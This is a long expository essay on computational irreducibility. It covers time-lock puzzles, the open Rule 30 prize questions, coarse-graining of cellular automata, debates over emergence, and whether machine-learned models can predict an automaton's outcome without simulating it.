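Ten squarings turn 2 into 2^1024, since each one doubles the exponent. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can find the remainder when 2^1024 is divided by 77 without doing the squarings. Euler's theorem implies that x^60 leaves a remainder of 1 for every x divisible by neither 7 nor 11, where 60 = (7 − 1) × (11 − 1). Multiples of 60 in the exponent therefore don't affect the remainder. Since 1,024 = 17 × 60 + 4, the remainder is the same as for 2^4, which is 16.

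With such a small N, anyone can see that the remainders repeat every four squarings. If N is the product of two secret primes with hundreds of digits each, the cycle is normally far too long to find. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed using this difficulty to make time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until somebody has done a chosen amount of computation. For a trillion squarings and an N of 2,048 binary digits, the puzzle's maker can find the answer with only a few thousand multiplications. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the trillion squarings in order.

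In 1999, Rivest set a public puzzle of this kind that required about 80 trillion squarings, and he expected it to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. He did all the squarings, but much faster than Rivest had expected.

Nobody has proved that the squarings must happen one after another. Somebody might find a fast way to factor N, or a way to skip squarings without factoring it. A proof that the squarings must be sequential would also prove P ≠ NC. If P equaled NC, a large enough parallel computer could find the answer in relatively few rounds for any number of squarings polynomial in the number of digits of N.

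For any particular N, a program that contains the two primes is a shortcut, since it works for every number of squarings. It exists whether or not anyone has written it. Like someone studying Rule 30, a person who knows only N has a simple rule, a long and irregular sequence, and no known way to skip ahead. The comparison is imperfect, because the maker of the puzzle deliberately hid a structure in N, and nobody has found a sign of anything similar in Rule 30. But it shows why a long failure to find a shortcut is weak evidence that there isn't one.

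### Simple rules from simple starts

Wolfram's claim is about simple rules, such as Rule 30, that show complex behaviour even from a single black cell. The theorems about Rule 110 and majority voting are about the worst case over all starting states. The hard states in their proofs contain carefully arranged wires, gates or gliders, which a random start would almost never produce in working order. Rule 110 eventually becomes predictable when it starts from a single black cell.

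P-completeness cannot settle whether a shortcut exists for a single starting row. Once that row is fixed, a question about the pattern consists of a row number and a position, so there are only about n² questions about the first n rows. Jin-Yi Cai and D. Sivakumar proved in the 1990s that a problem with so few inputs of each size cannot be P-complete unless every problem in P can be solved with logarithmic memory. In that case P would equal NC, and P-completeness would no longer be evidence that a problem is hard to parallelize.

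Machine C begins with a blank tape and provably has no large shortcut, so a simple start does not by itself prevent such a proof. However, C's instructions include an emulator for every other program and a clock that ends each stage on time. Rule 30's table has eight entries, and nobody chose them to make prediction hard. Proving Rule 30 irreducible would require a lower bound for one fixed pattern that holds against every kind of program. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow describes the same obstacle to proving P ≠ NP. A proof must show that every efficient algorithm fails, and he thinks researchers have no good approach to doing so.

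## Rule 30 as a test case

Rule 30, started from one black cell, tests Wolfram's claim more directly than machine C or the carefully arranged starting rows of Rule 110. The column below the starting cell makes the test sharper, because writing out row n takes at least 2n + 1 steps by any method, but the centre cell of that row is a single bit. For row 1,000,000, there is no obvious reason a program couldn't find that bit in about 20 steps, roughly the time it takes to read the row number.

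Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about this column.

1. Does the column always remain non-periodic, or does it repeat some finite pattern forever from some row on?
2. Do the two colours occur equally often on average, so that the share of black cells tends to exactly 1/2?
3. Does computing the nth cell take at least order n computational effort?

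Only the third question is about irreducibility. The first two are about whether the column resembles coin tosses in particular ways, and a sequence with those resemblances can still have a very fast shortcut. For example, the nth term of the Thue–Morse sequence is 1 if n has an odd number of 1s in binary and 0 otherwise. The sequence never becomes periodic, and its 0s and 1s are equally frequent, but finding term 1,000,000 only requires counting the 1s among 20 binary digits.

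| Sequence | Becomes periodic? | Equal frequencies? | Effort for the nth term, by known methods |
|---|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … | Yes | Yes | constant |
| Centre column of Rule 161 (white when n is a power of 2) | No | No | log n |
| Thue–Morse | No | Yes | log n |
| Binary digits of π | No | Unknown | slightly more than n |
| Centre column of Rule 30 | Unknown | Unknown | about n² |

A yes to the third question would imply a yes to the first, but not the reverse. If the column became periodic, a program could store the repeating pattern and find the nth cell from the remainder when n is divided by the period. Unequal frequencies would help much less with prediction. They would let someone guess a cell correctly slightly more than half the time, and Wolfram notes that they would compress the column only by a constant factor.

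The first billion cells of Rule 30's centre column show no sign of periodicity. Of these, 500,025,038 are black, and a billion fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about one time in nine. Every possible block of up to 22 cells also appears. But a long computation cannot establish what happens later. Wolfram describes a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 rows and then keeps a single colour for at least a million.

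### Between n and n²

The centre cell of row n depends only on a diamond of cells between it and the starting cell. The diamond contains about n²/2 cells, or 5 × 10^11 for row 1,000,000, whereas a method of order n would take roughly a million operations. Wolfram calls the choice of order n "somewhat arbitrary" and knows of no method that takes order n^γ operations for any γ below 2. The table method of Natal and Al-saadi saves a factor of log n, which leaves the exponent at 2.

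A method that took n^1.5 operations would find the millionth cell in about a billion operations, 500 times fewer than simulation. That would be a shortcut, but the answer to the third question could still be yes. Zwirn and Delahaye use a different criterion in their classification, which concerns whole rows. They do not count an automaton as irreducible if it takes n² steps to simulate but only order n to compute directly.

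The formal version of the question is also stricter than its wording. For the answer to be yes, effort divided by n must be unbounded for every machine. A machine that always took 5n steps would be consistent with "at least order n" but would make the formal answer no.

The answer could depend on how many tapes the Turing machine has, because going from several tapes to one can square the order of the running time. A method that took n^0.6 steps on two tapes might take n^1.2 on one. Wolfram expects any shortcut to be so fast that these details wouldn't matter.

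Very little is known about lower bounds. Wolfram lists even a lower bound of log n as unproven. If the column eventually repeated every 8 steps, for example, a machine would need only the last three binary digits of n to find the nth cell for all large n.

### Running the rule sideways

Each new cell in Rule 30 equals left XOR (centre OR right), so the left cell equals new XOR (centre OR right). Two adjacent columns therefore determine the column to their left, and repeating this step determines every column further left. Erica Jen used this property in 1986 to prove that if a run starts with finitely many black cells, at most one of its columns can become periodic.

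Suppose two adjacent columns both repeated every p rows from row T on. Every column to their left would then do the same. But the pattern spreads by only one cell per row, so a column far enough to the left is still white from row T to row T + p. It would have to stay white forever, yet it turns black when the edge of the pattern reaches it. If the two columns are not adjacent, the cells between them have finitely many possible states, so they also eventually repeat and the same argument applies.

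The theorem allows one exception, which could be the centre column. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) rules out the simplest kind, a column that eventually stays one colour.

If the centre column is black from some row on, the sideways rule makes the cells to its left alternate white and black without end. This requires infinitely many black cells in one row, which a finite start never produces. (Condrey credits Jen with excluding this case earlier.) If the column is white from some row on, its left neighbour always has the same colour as its right neighbour. Once the right neighbour turns black, it stays black, because its next colour is white XOR (black OR anything). The left neighbour then stays black too, and the same alternation follows. If the right neighbour never turns black, the whole row must be white, which is impossible because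 the outer edges of the pattern are always black.

The white case depends on the OR in the rule. Under Rule 90, which uses only XOR, a white cell between two black ones stays white forever.

The argument fails for a column that ends by alternating between black and white. Whenever the centre is white, its left and right neighbours have opposite colours, and the right neighbour no longer gets stuck on black. The Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler project held the centre to this alternation, with random cells to its right. The column next to it repeated every 56 steps until a disturbance from further right interrupted it, then returned to the same cycle at a different position. The question of whether the centre column can eventually repeat remains open for every period longer than one.

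### Machines with no memory to spare

A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. If one could read the binary digits of n, lowest first, and end in a state that gives the colour of the nth cell, it would need only about log n steps. Two states are enough for the Thue–Morse sequence, because the machine only has to track whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s.

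Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, proves that such a machine would need at least 8,191 states for the centre column of Rule 30. There are 8,191 strings of at most 12 binary digits, counting the empty one (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 4,096). For each string, Nersissian listed the colours of 31 cells whose row numbers end in those digits. If two strings left the machine in the same state, their lists would be identical. All 8,191 lists are different, so the machine must have a different state for each string.

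The proof uses only the first 131,072 cells and doesn't exclude a larger automaton. In a smaller version of the test, a random sequence scored the same as the centre column. The bound also doesn't apply to ordinary programs, which can use more memory as n grows.

### Order near the edges

The diagonals parallel to the two edges of the triangle are easier to analyse than the columns. Each eventually repeats, with a period that is a power of 2. The periods grow very slowly on the left. Counting the edge as the first diagonal, the period reaches 2 at the 4th diagonal, 4 at the 9th, 8 at the 30th and 16 at the 401st. The periods grow much faster on the right, where the 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler. Nersissian proves that the periods grow without limit on both sides.

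The striped region on the left covers much of the triangle. Its inner boundary moves away from the centre by about a quarter of a cell per row on average, while its outer edge moves one cell per row. If this continues, a program that skipped the stripes would avoid about 30% of the updates in the diamond, which reduces the work by only a constant factor. Nobody has proved that the boundary will never move back across the centre column.

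Each diagonal on the right side has an exact formula as a sum of binomial coefficients. For example, the fifth cell from the right in row n is black when C(n, 2) + C(n, 3) + C(n, 4) is odd. Lucas's theorem gives the parity of each term from the binary digits of n. In row 1,000,004, n ends in 100 in binary, so the first two terms are even, the third is odd, and the cell is black. Anyone who has the formula for a diagonal can find any cell on it without simulating the earlier rows.

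The formulas soon become very long. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata*, finds 105 terms in the formula for the 20th diagonal, 499 for the 28th, 3,979 for the 36th and 64,939 for the 44th. Each cell in the centre column lies on a different diagonal, with the cell in row n on diagonal n + 1. The formula for the centre cell of row 43 therefore has 64,939 terms, while simulation finds that cell in fewer than 1,000 updates.

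This growth doesn't prove that the centre column is hard to compute, because most of the terms have no effect on the centre cell. C(n, r) is zero whenever r is greater than n, and on the 44th diagonal r is never below 22. Only the terms with r from 22 to 43, at most 22 of the 64,939, can affect the centre cell in row 43. The difficulty is finding out which of those 22 are present. One way is to calculate them from the colours along the diagonal, but that requires the colour of the centre cell itself.

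A different kind of formula may also be shorter. Nersissian shortens the formula for the eighth diagonal from seven terms to three by allowing coefficients such as C(n + 10, 14). For the 31st diagonal, replacing the binomial coefficients with sequences from Rule 188 reduces the number of terms from 1,925 to 1,452. A lower bound would have to cover every formula and every other kind of program.

### What an answer would show

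*Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler* listed all three problems as open in October 2026, and no solution was known by early December. Wolfram strongly suspects that the answer to the third is yes.

Rule 22 is non-linear but easy to predict from a simple start. It makes a cell black when exactly one of the three cells above it was black. Chan-López and Martín-Ruiz (2026), in *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30*, prove that if the first row has one black cell, the black cells in every even-numbered row are at least four places apart. They are too far apart to interfere in the next row, and binomial coefficients give the whole pattern. Nobody has found a similar simplification for Rule 30.

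If the answer to the third question is no, the best-known candidate for irreducibility has a shortcut, at least for its centre column. Other systems could still be irreducible. But people have failed to find a formula for Rule 30 for about 40 years, so a shortcut would make similar failures with other systems much weaker evidence that those systems are irreducible.

A yes answer would provide a lower bound for a simple rule, started from a single cell, that nobody designed to be hard. It would not show that simulation is close to the best method, because a program that takes n^1.5 operations could still exist. Ruling out such programs would require a lower bound of n^γ for every γ below 2, a version of the problem that Wolfram also suggests. A bound on total work would not limit parallel time either.

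One such proof would also leave open how common irreducibility is. If it relied on a special feature of Rule 30, as Condrey's proof relies on the OR, it might not extend even to the other elementary automata that look equally complicated.

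## Predicting large-scale features instead of exact states

The Rule 30 Prizes concern the exact colour of a single cell, which is more detail than scientists usually need. An engineer can work with the pressure of a gas without knowing where any of its molecules are. Israeli and Goldenfeld raised this point against Wolfram in 2004, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They argued that irreducibility would threaten physics only if predictions had to be infinitely precise. Most physical models are accurate only down to a certain scale. They then looked for elementary cellular automata that are hard to predict cell by cell but easy to predict in summary.

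### Summarising before or after

Coarse-graining divides a row of cells into blocks of N cells and uses a fixed map P to replace each block with one symbol. The resulting row of symbols is useful for prediction if it follows a rule of its own, so that it can be updated without going back to the original cells.

Take three neighbouring blocks x, y and z of an automaton A. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so these 3N cells determine the N cells in the middle position N steps later. If A^N(x, y, z) stands for that later block, P is a coarse-graining of A when there is an automaton B such that, for every choice of x, y and z,

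P(A^N(x, y, z)) = B(P(x), P(y), P(z)).

On the left side of the equation, A runs for N steps and P summarises the result. On the right side, P summarises the starting blocks and B runs for one step. If the two sides always agree after one step of B, they agree after any number of steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld exclude maps that give every block the same symbol, because these satisfy the equation but preserve no information about the blocks.

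Rule 146 is a good example because its patterns look random. It makes a cell black when the three cells above it are 001, 100 or 111. Let N be 3, and let P map the block 111 to black and the other seven blocks to white.

Suppose three neighbouring cells in a row are all black. The five cells above them contain three overlapping triples, each of which must be 001, 100 or 111. If the first triple is 001, the second starts with 01, which no permitted triple does. If the first is 100, the second must be 001, and then the third starts with 01. So all three triples are 111, and all five cells are black. By the same reasoning, the row above that has seven black cells in this position, and the row above that has nine. A block is therefore 111 after three steps exactly when all three starting blocks were 111. The summary follows Rule 128, which makes a cell black only if all three cells above it are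 black.

For most maps P, no rule B works. Under Rule 30, for example, let N be 2, and let P map the block 11 to black and all other blocks to white. After two steps, the blocks 00, 00, 00 lead to 00, while 00, 00, 10 lead to 11. Both starting rows have the summary white, white, white, but one result is white and the other is black, so no rule B can predict the later summary from the earlier one.

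Coarse-graining alone reduces the computation only by a constant factor. With blocks of three cells, the summary has a third as many cells per row and a third as many rows, so running B takes about a ninth as many updates. Prediction takes much less computation only if B has a shortcut, as Rule 128 does. Under Rule 128, a cell is black at step t exactly when that cell and the t cells on each side of it were black at the start.

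### Which rules have a coarse-graining

Israeli and Goldenfeld's 2006 paper *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* gives the fullest account of the search. They tried every way of mapping blocks of up to four cells to two symbols. For blocks of N cells there are 2^(2^N) − 2 such maps, which is 14 for blocks of two and 65,534 for blocks of four. Blocks of two were enough to coarse-grain about a third of the 256 elementary rules.

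They also searched from the other direction, starting with just two blocks that shared a symbol and merging more blocks wherever the equation failed. This loses as little information as possible, and the resulting automaton can have many symbols. Together, the two searches found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that the searches failed on these rules only because they ran out of computing power.

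Rule 184 is especially natural to summarize because its black cells behave like cars on a one-lane road, each moving right if the next cell is empty. A summary in blocks of two cells needs three symbols, for no cars, one car and two cars, and shows where the traffic jams are. Blocks of ten cells need only 21 symbols, although there are 1,024 possible blocks.

| Automaton | Cells per block | What the summary obeys | What the summary records |
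|---|:-:|---|---|
| Rule 105 | 2 | Rule 150 | Whether the two cells match |
| Rule 146 | 3 | Rule 128 | Whether the block is all black |
| Rule 184 | 2 | A three-symbol rule | The number of cars |
| Rule 110 | 5 | Rule 0, which turns everything white | Whether the block is 01010 |
| Rule 110 | 6 | A 63-symbol rule | Everything except the difference between two blocks |

Rule 110 matters most here because it is universal. The 63-symbol summary merges two of the 64 possible blocks because both lead to the same later rows. Larger blocks allow more merging, and with 12-cell blocks, 1,131 of the 4,096 symbols are unnecessary. But this merging removes only redundant detail. The summary can still carry out every computation that Rule 110 can, so it is no easier to predict in general.

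The summary that obeys Rule 0 is easy to predict. It maps the block 01010 to black and every other block of five cells to white. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so the block can occur only in the starting row, and every later row of the summary is white. Israeli and Goldenfeld presented this as proof that an irreducible system can have predictable coarse-grained behaviour, "however trivial".

Later searches used faster algorithms. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, found that the share of elementary rules with a coarse-graining rises strongly with block size. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, worked on the slightly different problem of finding every pair of elementary rules in which one is a coarse-graining of the other. Blocks of seven cells have about 3.4 × 10^38 possible maps,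 too many to try them all, so their program builds a map one block at a time and abandons it as soon as the equation fails.

This search ran on an ordinary laptop and covered every pair for blocks of up to seven cells. It found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six cells. Twenty rules still had none, namely the 16 earlier exceptions plus Rules 37 and 164 and their colour-swapped versions. Song and Grochow point out that nobody has a general method for proving that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size.

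The list of exceptions may be even shorter. Hudcová and Mikolov (2021) report in *Computational Hierarchy of Elementary Cellular Automata* that a further search by Dzwinel and Magiera in 2015 left only Rules 30 and 45 and their symmetric counterparts.

### What the summaries leave out

The method that worked for Rule 110 works for most rules. If a rule never produces a certain block, P can map that block to black and all others to white. The summary will then follow Rule 0, but it predicts only that the missing block stays missing.

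This explains nearly all of the 240 successes. Only 30 of the 256 elementary rules can produce every possible block. Each of the other 226 has a block it can't produce, so it must have a coarse-graining to Rule 0 once the blocks are long enough. Fourteen of the 30 only copy cells, invert them or combine them by XOR, and these all have coarse-grainings too. For example, two steps of Rule 90 make each cell the XOR of the cells two places to its left and right, so if the cells are grouped in pairs, the first cells of the pairs follow Rule 90 by themselves.

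That leaves 16 rules, the same 16 that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain. One would therefore expect the figure of 240 even if no complicated rule had an informative summary. This also means that Rules 37 and 164 must have coarse-grainings with blocks of more than seven cells. Magiera and Dzwinel's rising share is unsurprising too, since longer blocks are more likely to be missing. Of the 56 coarse-grainings that Song and Grochow added, 32 lead to Rule 0 or its counterpart, Rule 255.

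Rule 146's summary is only slightly more informative. Three neighbouring cells can all be black at step 10 only if 23 neighbouring cells were black at the start. If coin tosses set the starting row, the chance of this at any given place is about one in 8 million. The summary soon becomes almost entirely white and omits the complicated pattern that the cells keep forming.

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for a better example among other universal automata. One has 14 symbols and can emulate every other one-dimensional automaton. Its designers, Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, left some entries in its rule table open. When Israeli and Goldenfeld set these entries to leave the cell unchanged, they found a summary with four symbols that tracks three kinds of persistent structure. Under the summary's rule, nothing ever changes. It correctly predicts that these structures will stay where they are,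 but gives no information about the computation around them.

No easily predicted summary could record the results of all such computations, because it would provide a large shortcut for every program, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. A universal automaton can have predictable features, but they cannot include everything someone might want to know about it.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also gave a general reason to expect coarse-grainings at large scales. For blocks of four cells, the table for A^N has 4,096 entries, but the eight entries of the original rule determine all of them. Larger blocks make the table much larger but hardly change the length of its shortest description. They conjectured that this regularity makes coarse-grainings easier to find, and that almost every automaton has one at a large enough scale.

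To test the conjecture, they generated random rule tables with short descriptions and looked for maps to two symbols. The shorter the description, the more often they succeeded. Since many of these rules never produce some of their symbols, they repeated the test using only maps that send half of the symbols to black and half to white, and got similar results. This does not completely exclude the trivial solution, because if a rule never produces half of its symbols, a map can send all the symbols it does produce to the same color. The experiment also used artificial tables, so it is only indirect evidence that Rule 30 has a coarse-graining.

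### Forecasts that are not coarse-grainings

A rule with no known coarse-graining can still be predictable in other ways. Hudcová and Mikolov looked for starting rows on which a complicated rule imitates a simpler one. They replaced each 0 and each 1 with a fixed block of k cells and checked whether k steps of the complicated rule then acted like one step of a simpler rule. They found that Rules 30 and 45 and their mirror images cannot imitate any automaton with more than one symbol using blocks of up to 11 cells. They conjecture that this holds for blocks of every size, which they take to suggest that no part of such a rule's behaviour can be predicted efficiently.

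This suggestion goes too far, since exact formulas exist for the diagonals on the right side of Rule 30's triangle.

Rule 30 also has very predictable statistics. If coin tosses set the starting row, all blocks of a given length remain equally likely at every step. The number of black cells among a million neighbouring cells in row 1,000,000 will therefore be within 1,000 of 500,000 about 95% of the time. Irreducibility doesn't prevent this rough forecast, which requires no simulation. The forecast doesn't satisfy the coarse-graining equation, because it gives probabilities rather than a rule for computing each summary from the previous one. It can be wrong for a particular starting row, and it doesn't predict the colour of a particular cell.

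### Emergence as the need to simulate

Some philosophers have used irreducibility to define emergence. Roughly, a phenomenon is emergent if it belongs to a whole system and would be surprising even to someone who knew all about the parts. In 1997, Mark Bedau proposed that a property is weakly emergent if it can be derived only by simulation, which means working through the interactions of the parts step by step.

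Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, illustrates the idea with a pendulum and a pinball machine. An ideal pendulum's position at time t is A cos(ωt), where A is the size of the swing and ω sets its speed, so we can calculate the position without following each swing. Nobody has a similar formula for the pinball. On Bedau's account, the ball's position is weakly emergent if no such formula is possible. Weak emergence involves no new forces or substances, but it is meant to be an objective fact that no future discovery could change. Bedau relied on computational irreducibility to guarantee this.

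Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility cannot provide such a guarantee. The argument has the following steps.

1. On every available reading, irreducibility rules out only predictions that are perfect in some respect, for example because they cover every case, are exact, or beat simulation however far ahead they look.
2. Scientific predictions are never perfect in these ways, and we still count many of them as successful.
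3. An irreducible process can therefore be predictable by the standards that scientists use.
4. Accounts like Bedau's need irreducibility to make emergent phenomena unpredictable in a way that ordinary phenomena are not.
5. If these accounts demand perfect prediction, every natural phenomenon counts as emergent. If they demand less, irreducibility no longer guarantees that prediction will fail.

Technical results support only the first step. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no single algorithm can correctly determine whether each possible program halts, but an algorithm can still be right about a great many programs. Comparisons in O-notation apply to large inputs. For example, Tabatabaei Ghomi gives two programs for counting bacteria over n generations, and the one with the worse growth rate needs fewer operations until n reaches 10. Some people also interpret irreducibility as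 NP-hardness, meaning that a problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, but many NP-hard problems have fast methods that give good approximate answers.

These results show that some irreducible systems can be predicted at a lower standard, but not that lowering the standard always helps. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites Israeli and Goldenfeld for the claim that irreducibility, however one defines it, disappears in a coarse-grained view of an automaton. Israeli and Goldenfeld's own results contradict this, since the 63-symbol summary of Rule 110 is still universal. The summary that obeys Rule 0 is predictable, but only because it retains almost no information.

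Approximation can be hard too. In 3-SAT problems where every condition involves three different variables, setting the variables at random satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee appreciably more than that, even when all the conditions can be satisfied.

The second step is a hard-to-dispute observation about scientific practice. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates it with the Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade forecasts. For a forecast of rain or no rain, it adds the squared errors in the two probabilities and averages the total over many days, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst score. Someone who is right on 60% of days and always claims 60% confidence scores 0.48. Claiming 90% confidence instead would worsen the score to 0.66.

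A defender of Bedau can also use graded predictions to argue that relaxing the standard of prediction need not make emergence a matter of opinion. A forecaster who always assigns 50% to each outcome scores 0.5 without knowing anything. If no fast method could do noticeably better on the centre column of Rule 30, the column would be unpredictable even by a standard that doesn't require perfect predictions. Irreducibility does not imply this, so the defender would need a stronger property, similar to pseudorandomness. Nobody has proved that Rule 30 has such a property, but it would be just as objective as irreducibility.

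The claim that a demand for perfection would make everything emergent is also doubtful. Nobody can measure a real pendulum perfectly, but irreducibility concerns how much computation a prediction takes once the rule and starting state are known. By that standard, the ideal pendulum and Rule 90 have shortcuts, while Rule 30 may not, even though a computer can represent both rules exactly. The distinction is therefore real for mathematical models. Tabatabaei Ghomi could answer that the debate about emergence began with natural phenomena such as life and the mind, where forecasts never come close to perfection. Whether the objection succeeds depends largely on whether emergence is meant to describe models or to explain why real phenomena surprise us.

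Bedau later suggested that emergence comes in degrees. In 2008, Paul Hovda tried to measure the degree of emergence by how much simulation a phenomenon requires, but found that the amount depends on the formal system used to derive the phenomenon. Tabatabaei Ghomi takes this to show that any such measure would be arbitrary. But this arbitrariness is limited for Turing machines, because changing the number of tapes cannot eliminate a shortcut as large as Rule 90's.

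### Surprise and irreducibility

*Explaining Emergence* separates the objective part of emergence from the subjective part. For Zwirn, the objective part is irreducibility, which means that every computation must follow nearly the same path. The subjective part is the surprise people feel because they cannot carry out the steps in their heads. Beings who could imagine thousands of steps at once would be less easily surprised, but any finite mind would eventually reach its limit, and the process would be irreducible for all of them.

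This answers part of Tabatabaei Ghomi's objection, because it doesn't require emergent phenomena to be unpredictable in practice. But Zwirn acknowledges that nobody has proved any function to be irreducible in the required sense, so no phenomenon has yet been shown to be emergent.

One of Zwirn's examples suggests that one of the two parts can hold without the other. Langton's ant moves around a grid of black and white squares. On a white square it turns left, and on a black square it turns right. Either way, the square changes colour and the ant moves forward one square. If the grid starts out white, the ant's path looks random for about 10,000 steps. Then the ant repeats a 104-step pattern forever, moving away in a straight line.

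The ant's straight line is surprising, and people discovered it by simulation, but the path from this starting grid is reducible. A program that stores the irregular part of the path can find any later position by dividing the number of remaining steps by 104. Philippe Huneman, who developed Bedau's idea, added the condition that emergent phenomena should show stable regularities at a higher level. The straight line meets this condition because it is easy to predict once it has begun. Irreducibility may explain why people need simulations to discover a phenomenon, but reducible phenomena can also surprise them.

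### Finding the right variables

The physicist Didier Sornette takes the objection further than Israeli and Goldenfeld did. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), he calls Wolfram's message misleading and writes that irreducibility "reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables". The molecules in a room move chaotically, but the gas as a whole obeys a simple law, pV = nRT, which relates its pressure, volume, amount and temperature. On this view, a system that seems unpredictable at one scale becomes regular when described at the right scale.

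The advice to predict large-scale features is useful to a scientist choosing what to measure, but it doesn't address whether exact states can be predicted without simulation. The gas law predicts pressure, but it doesn't provide a faster way to find where a particular molecule will be. If computing that position is irreducible, knowing the gas law doesn't make it reducible.

The gas is also an unusually favourable example. The law describes averages over an enormous number of molecules in equilibrium, and it does not come from a map that satisfies the coarse-graining equation. In *Coarse Graining of Partitioned Cellular Automata*, Costa and De Melo tried to coarse-grain lattice gases by discarding information about the number of particles, but they found it difficult to obtain a summary that still followed a deterministic rule.

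The right variables may not exist. Sornette illustrates Wolfram's claim with Rule 110 and cites Israeli and Goldenfeld in reply, but their predictable summary of Rule 110 records only whether a block is 01010. No choice of variables can make it easy to predict the result of every computation in Rule 110. Asking for less detail doesn't always help either. In 2026, researchers found an automaton whose broad outcome they could not predict from its starting state.

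Even if good variables exist, finding them may take a lot of computation. Song and Grochow ask whether finding a coarse-graining between two given automata is NEXP-complete, which would put it among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. In that case, some brute-force searching would probably be unavoidable. Their own program's work grew about tenfold with each additional cell per block, far more slowly than trying every map, so the problem may be easier than that. But elementary automata have only two colours and eight-entry rule tables, while a scientist studying an economy or an ecosystem has no comparable list of candidate variables to search.

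Even a good summary of a system at every scale might not be enough to predict its final outcome. Physicists often use renormalisation to coarse-grain a material, repeatedly replacing its description with a simpler one for larger and larger blocks. The description usually approaches a fixed point that identifies the material's phase. Watson, Onorati and Cubitt (2021), in *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows*, constructed such a procedure for a theoretical quantum material. A computer can carry out each round efficiently, and the procedure always approaches one of two fixed points, only one of which has a gap between the lowest energy and the next.

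Watson and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine in every case which fixed point the description will approach, even if the starting description is known exactly. Two descriptions can stay extremely close for a number of rounds that no algorithm can calculate, and then suddenly separate. The theorem concerns an unlimited number of rounds, so it does not show that the result of a fixed number of rounds is hard to find. But because the unpredictable property of this material is a large-scale one, the theorem does refute the idea that a suitable coarse-graining always makes large-scale behaviour predictable.

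## Whether learned models can predict without simulating

A coarse-graining is useful only if somebody finds the right summary and the rule it follows. Machine learning is another way to search for such regularities. Training on many pairs of starting and later states adjusts a neural network's weights until its output for each starting state matches the later state as closely as possible. The trained network could use a regularity that nobody has noticed, even in a process like Rule 30.

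Wolfram doubts that networks will often find fast ways to predict such processes. In a 2024 essay, *Can AI Solve Science?*, he argued that AI can exploit pockets of reducibility, the parts of a process that have shortcuts, but cannot get around irreducibility. A trained network is a program, so a lower bound that holds for all programs also holds for networks. But Wolfram's view is hard to test, because any success by a network can count as a newly discovered pocket.

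Training also takes computation, and the examples usually come from simulations, so a network that makes only one forecast after training on a million simulations has saved no work. It saves work only if people use it many times, or if it can predict further ahead than its training examples extend.

### An automaton with three endings

In 2026, a group of physicists tested learned prediction on an automaton modelled on living cells that signal to one another. It has 196 cells on a 14-by-14 triangular grid whose opposite edges join. Each cell releases two kinds of molecule, each at a high or low rate, so it has four possible states. At every step, each cell senses the molecules from the whole grid, with nearby cells counting for more, and changes state if a concentration has crossed a threshold. Only the starting state is random.

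From a disordered start, the grid always ends in one of three ways: it freezes, straight waves travel across it forever, or spiral waves do. This takes between a few hundred and tens of thousands of steps.

The physicists ran the automaton a million times and trained six kinds of model to predict only whether a run would end frozen or moving. They used up to 850,000 runs for training and 100,000 others for testing. The simplest model, logistic regression, takes a weighted sum of all the cells. The most elaborate, a convolutional network, detects local patterns. About 73% of runs ended in motion, so a model that always predicted "moving" would be right 73% of the time. The physicists therefore averaged the success rates on the two kinds of run, so that any constant prediction would score 50%. Every model scored about 50%, and increasing the training data from 1,000 runs to 850,000 made no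 difference.

They also took one starting state and ran it another 588 times, each time changing one randomly chosen cell. About half of these changes led to a different type of ending. If that starting state is typical, predictions based on a summary that ignores individual cells will often be wrong.

None of this proves that the ending is hard to compute. Imagine an automaton that freezes exactly when an odd number of its cells start out releasing the first molecule at the high rate. Changing one cell would often reverse the outcome, and no single cell would carry any information about the ending, as the physicists also found in their automaton. Standard models often fail to learn such odd-or-even rules from examples, even though anyone could find the answer by counting the cells that start at the high rate. The physicists do not claim to have established irreducibility.

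Their models also had to predict the outcome directly from the starting state and could not compute the steps in between. Simulating the system takes little computation. Adding up the signals of two molecules from 196 cells at 196 places takes about 77,000 additions per step, so 10,000 steps need fewer than a billion, which a laptop can do in seconds.

The physicists learned more by watching the runs. They drew the four states as arrows pointing right, up, left and down, and found vortices, which are points around which the arrows make a complete turn, clockwise or anticlockwise. The vortices form within about 20 steps and then wander. When two vortices that turn in opposite directions meet, both disappear. If every vortex disappears, the grid freezes or settles into straight waves, while a surviving pair produces spirals.

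A much simpler model omits the cells' signalling rule and has only particles that wander at random and vanish in pairs when they meet. It closely reproduces how the time until the last pair disappears depends on grid size. But it gives only statistics, so it cannot be used to predict whether a particular run will freeze.

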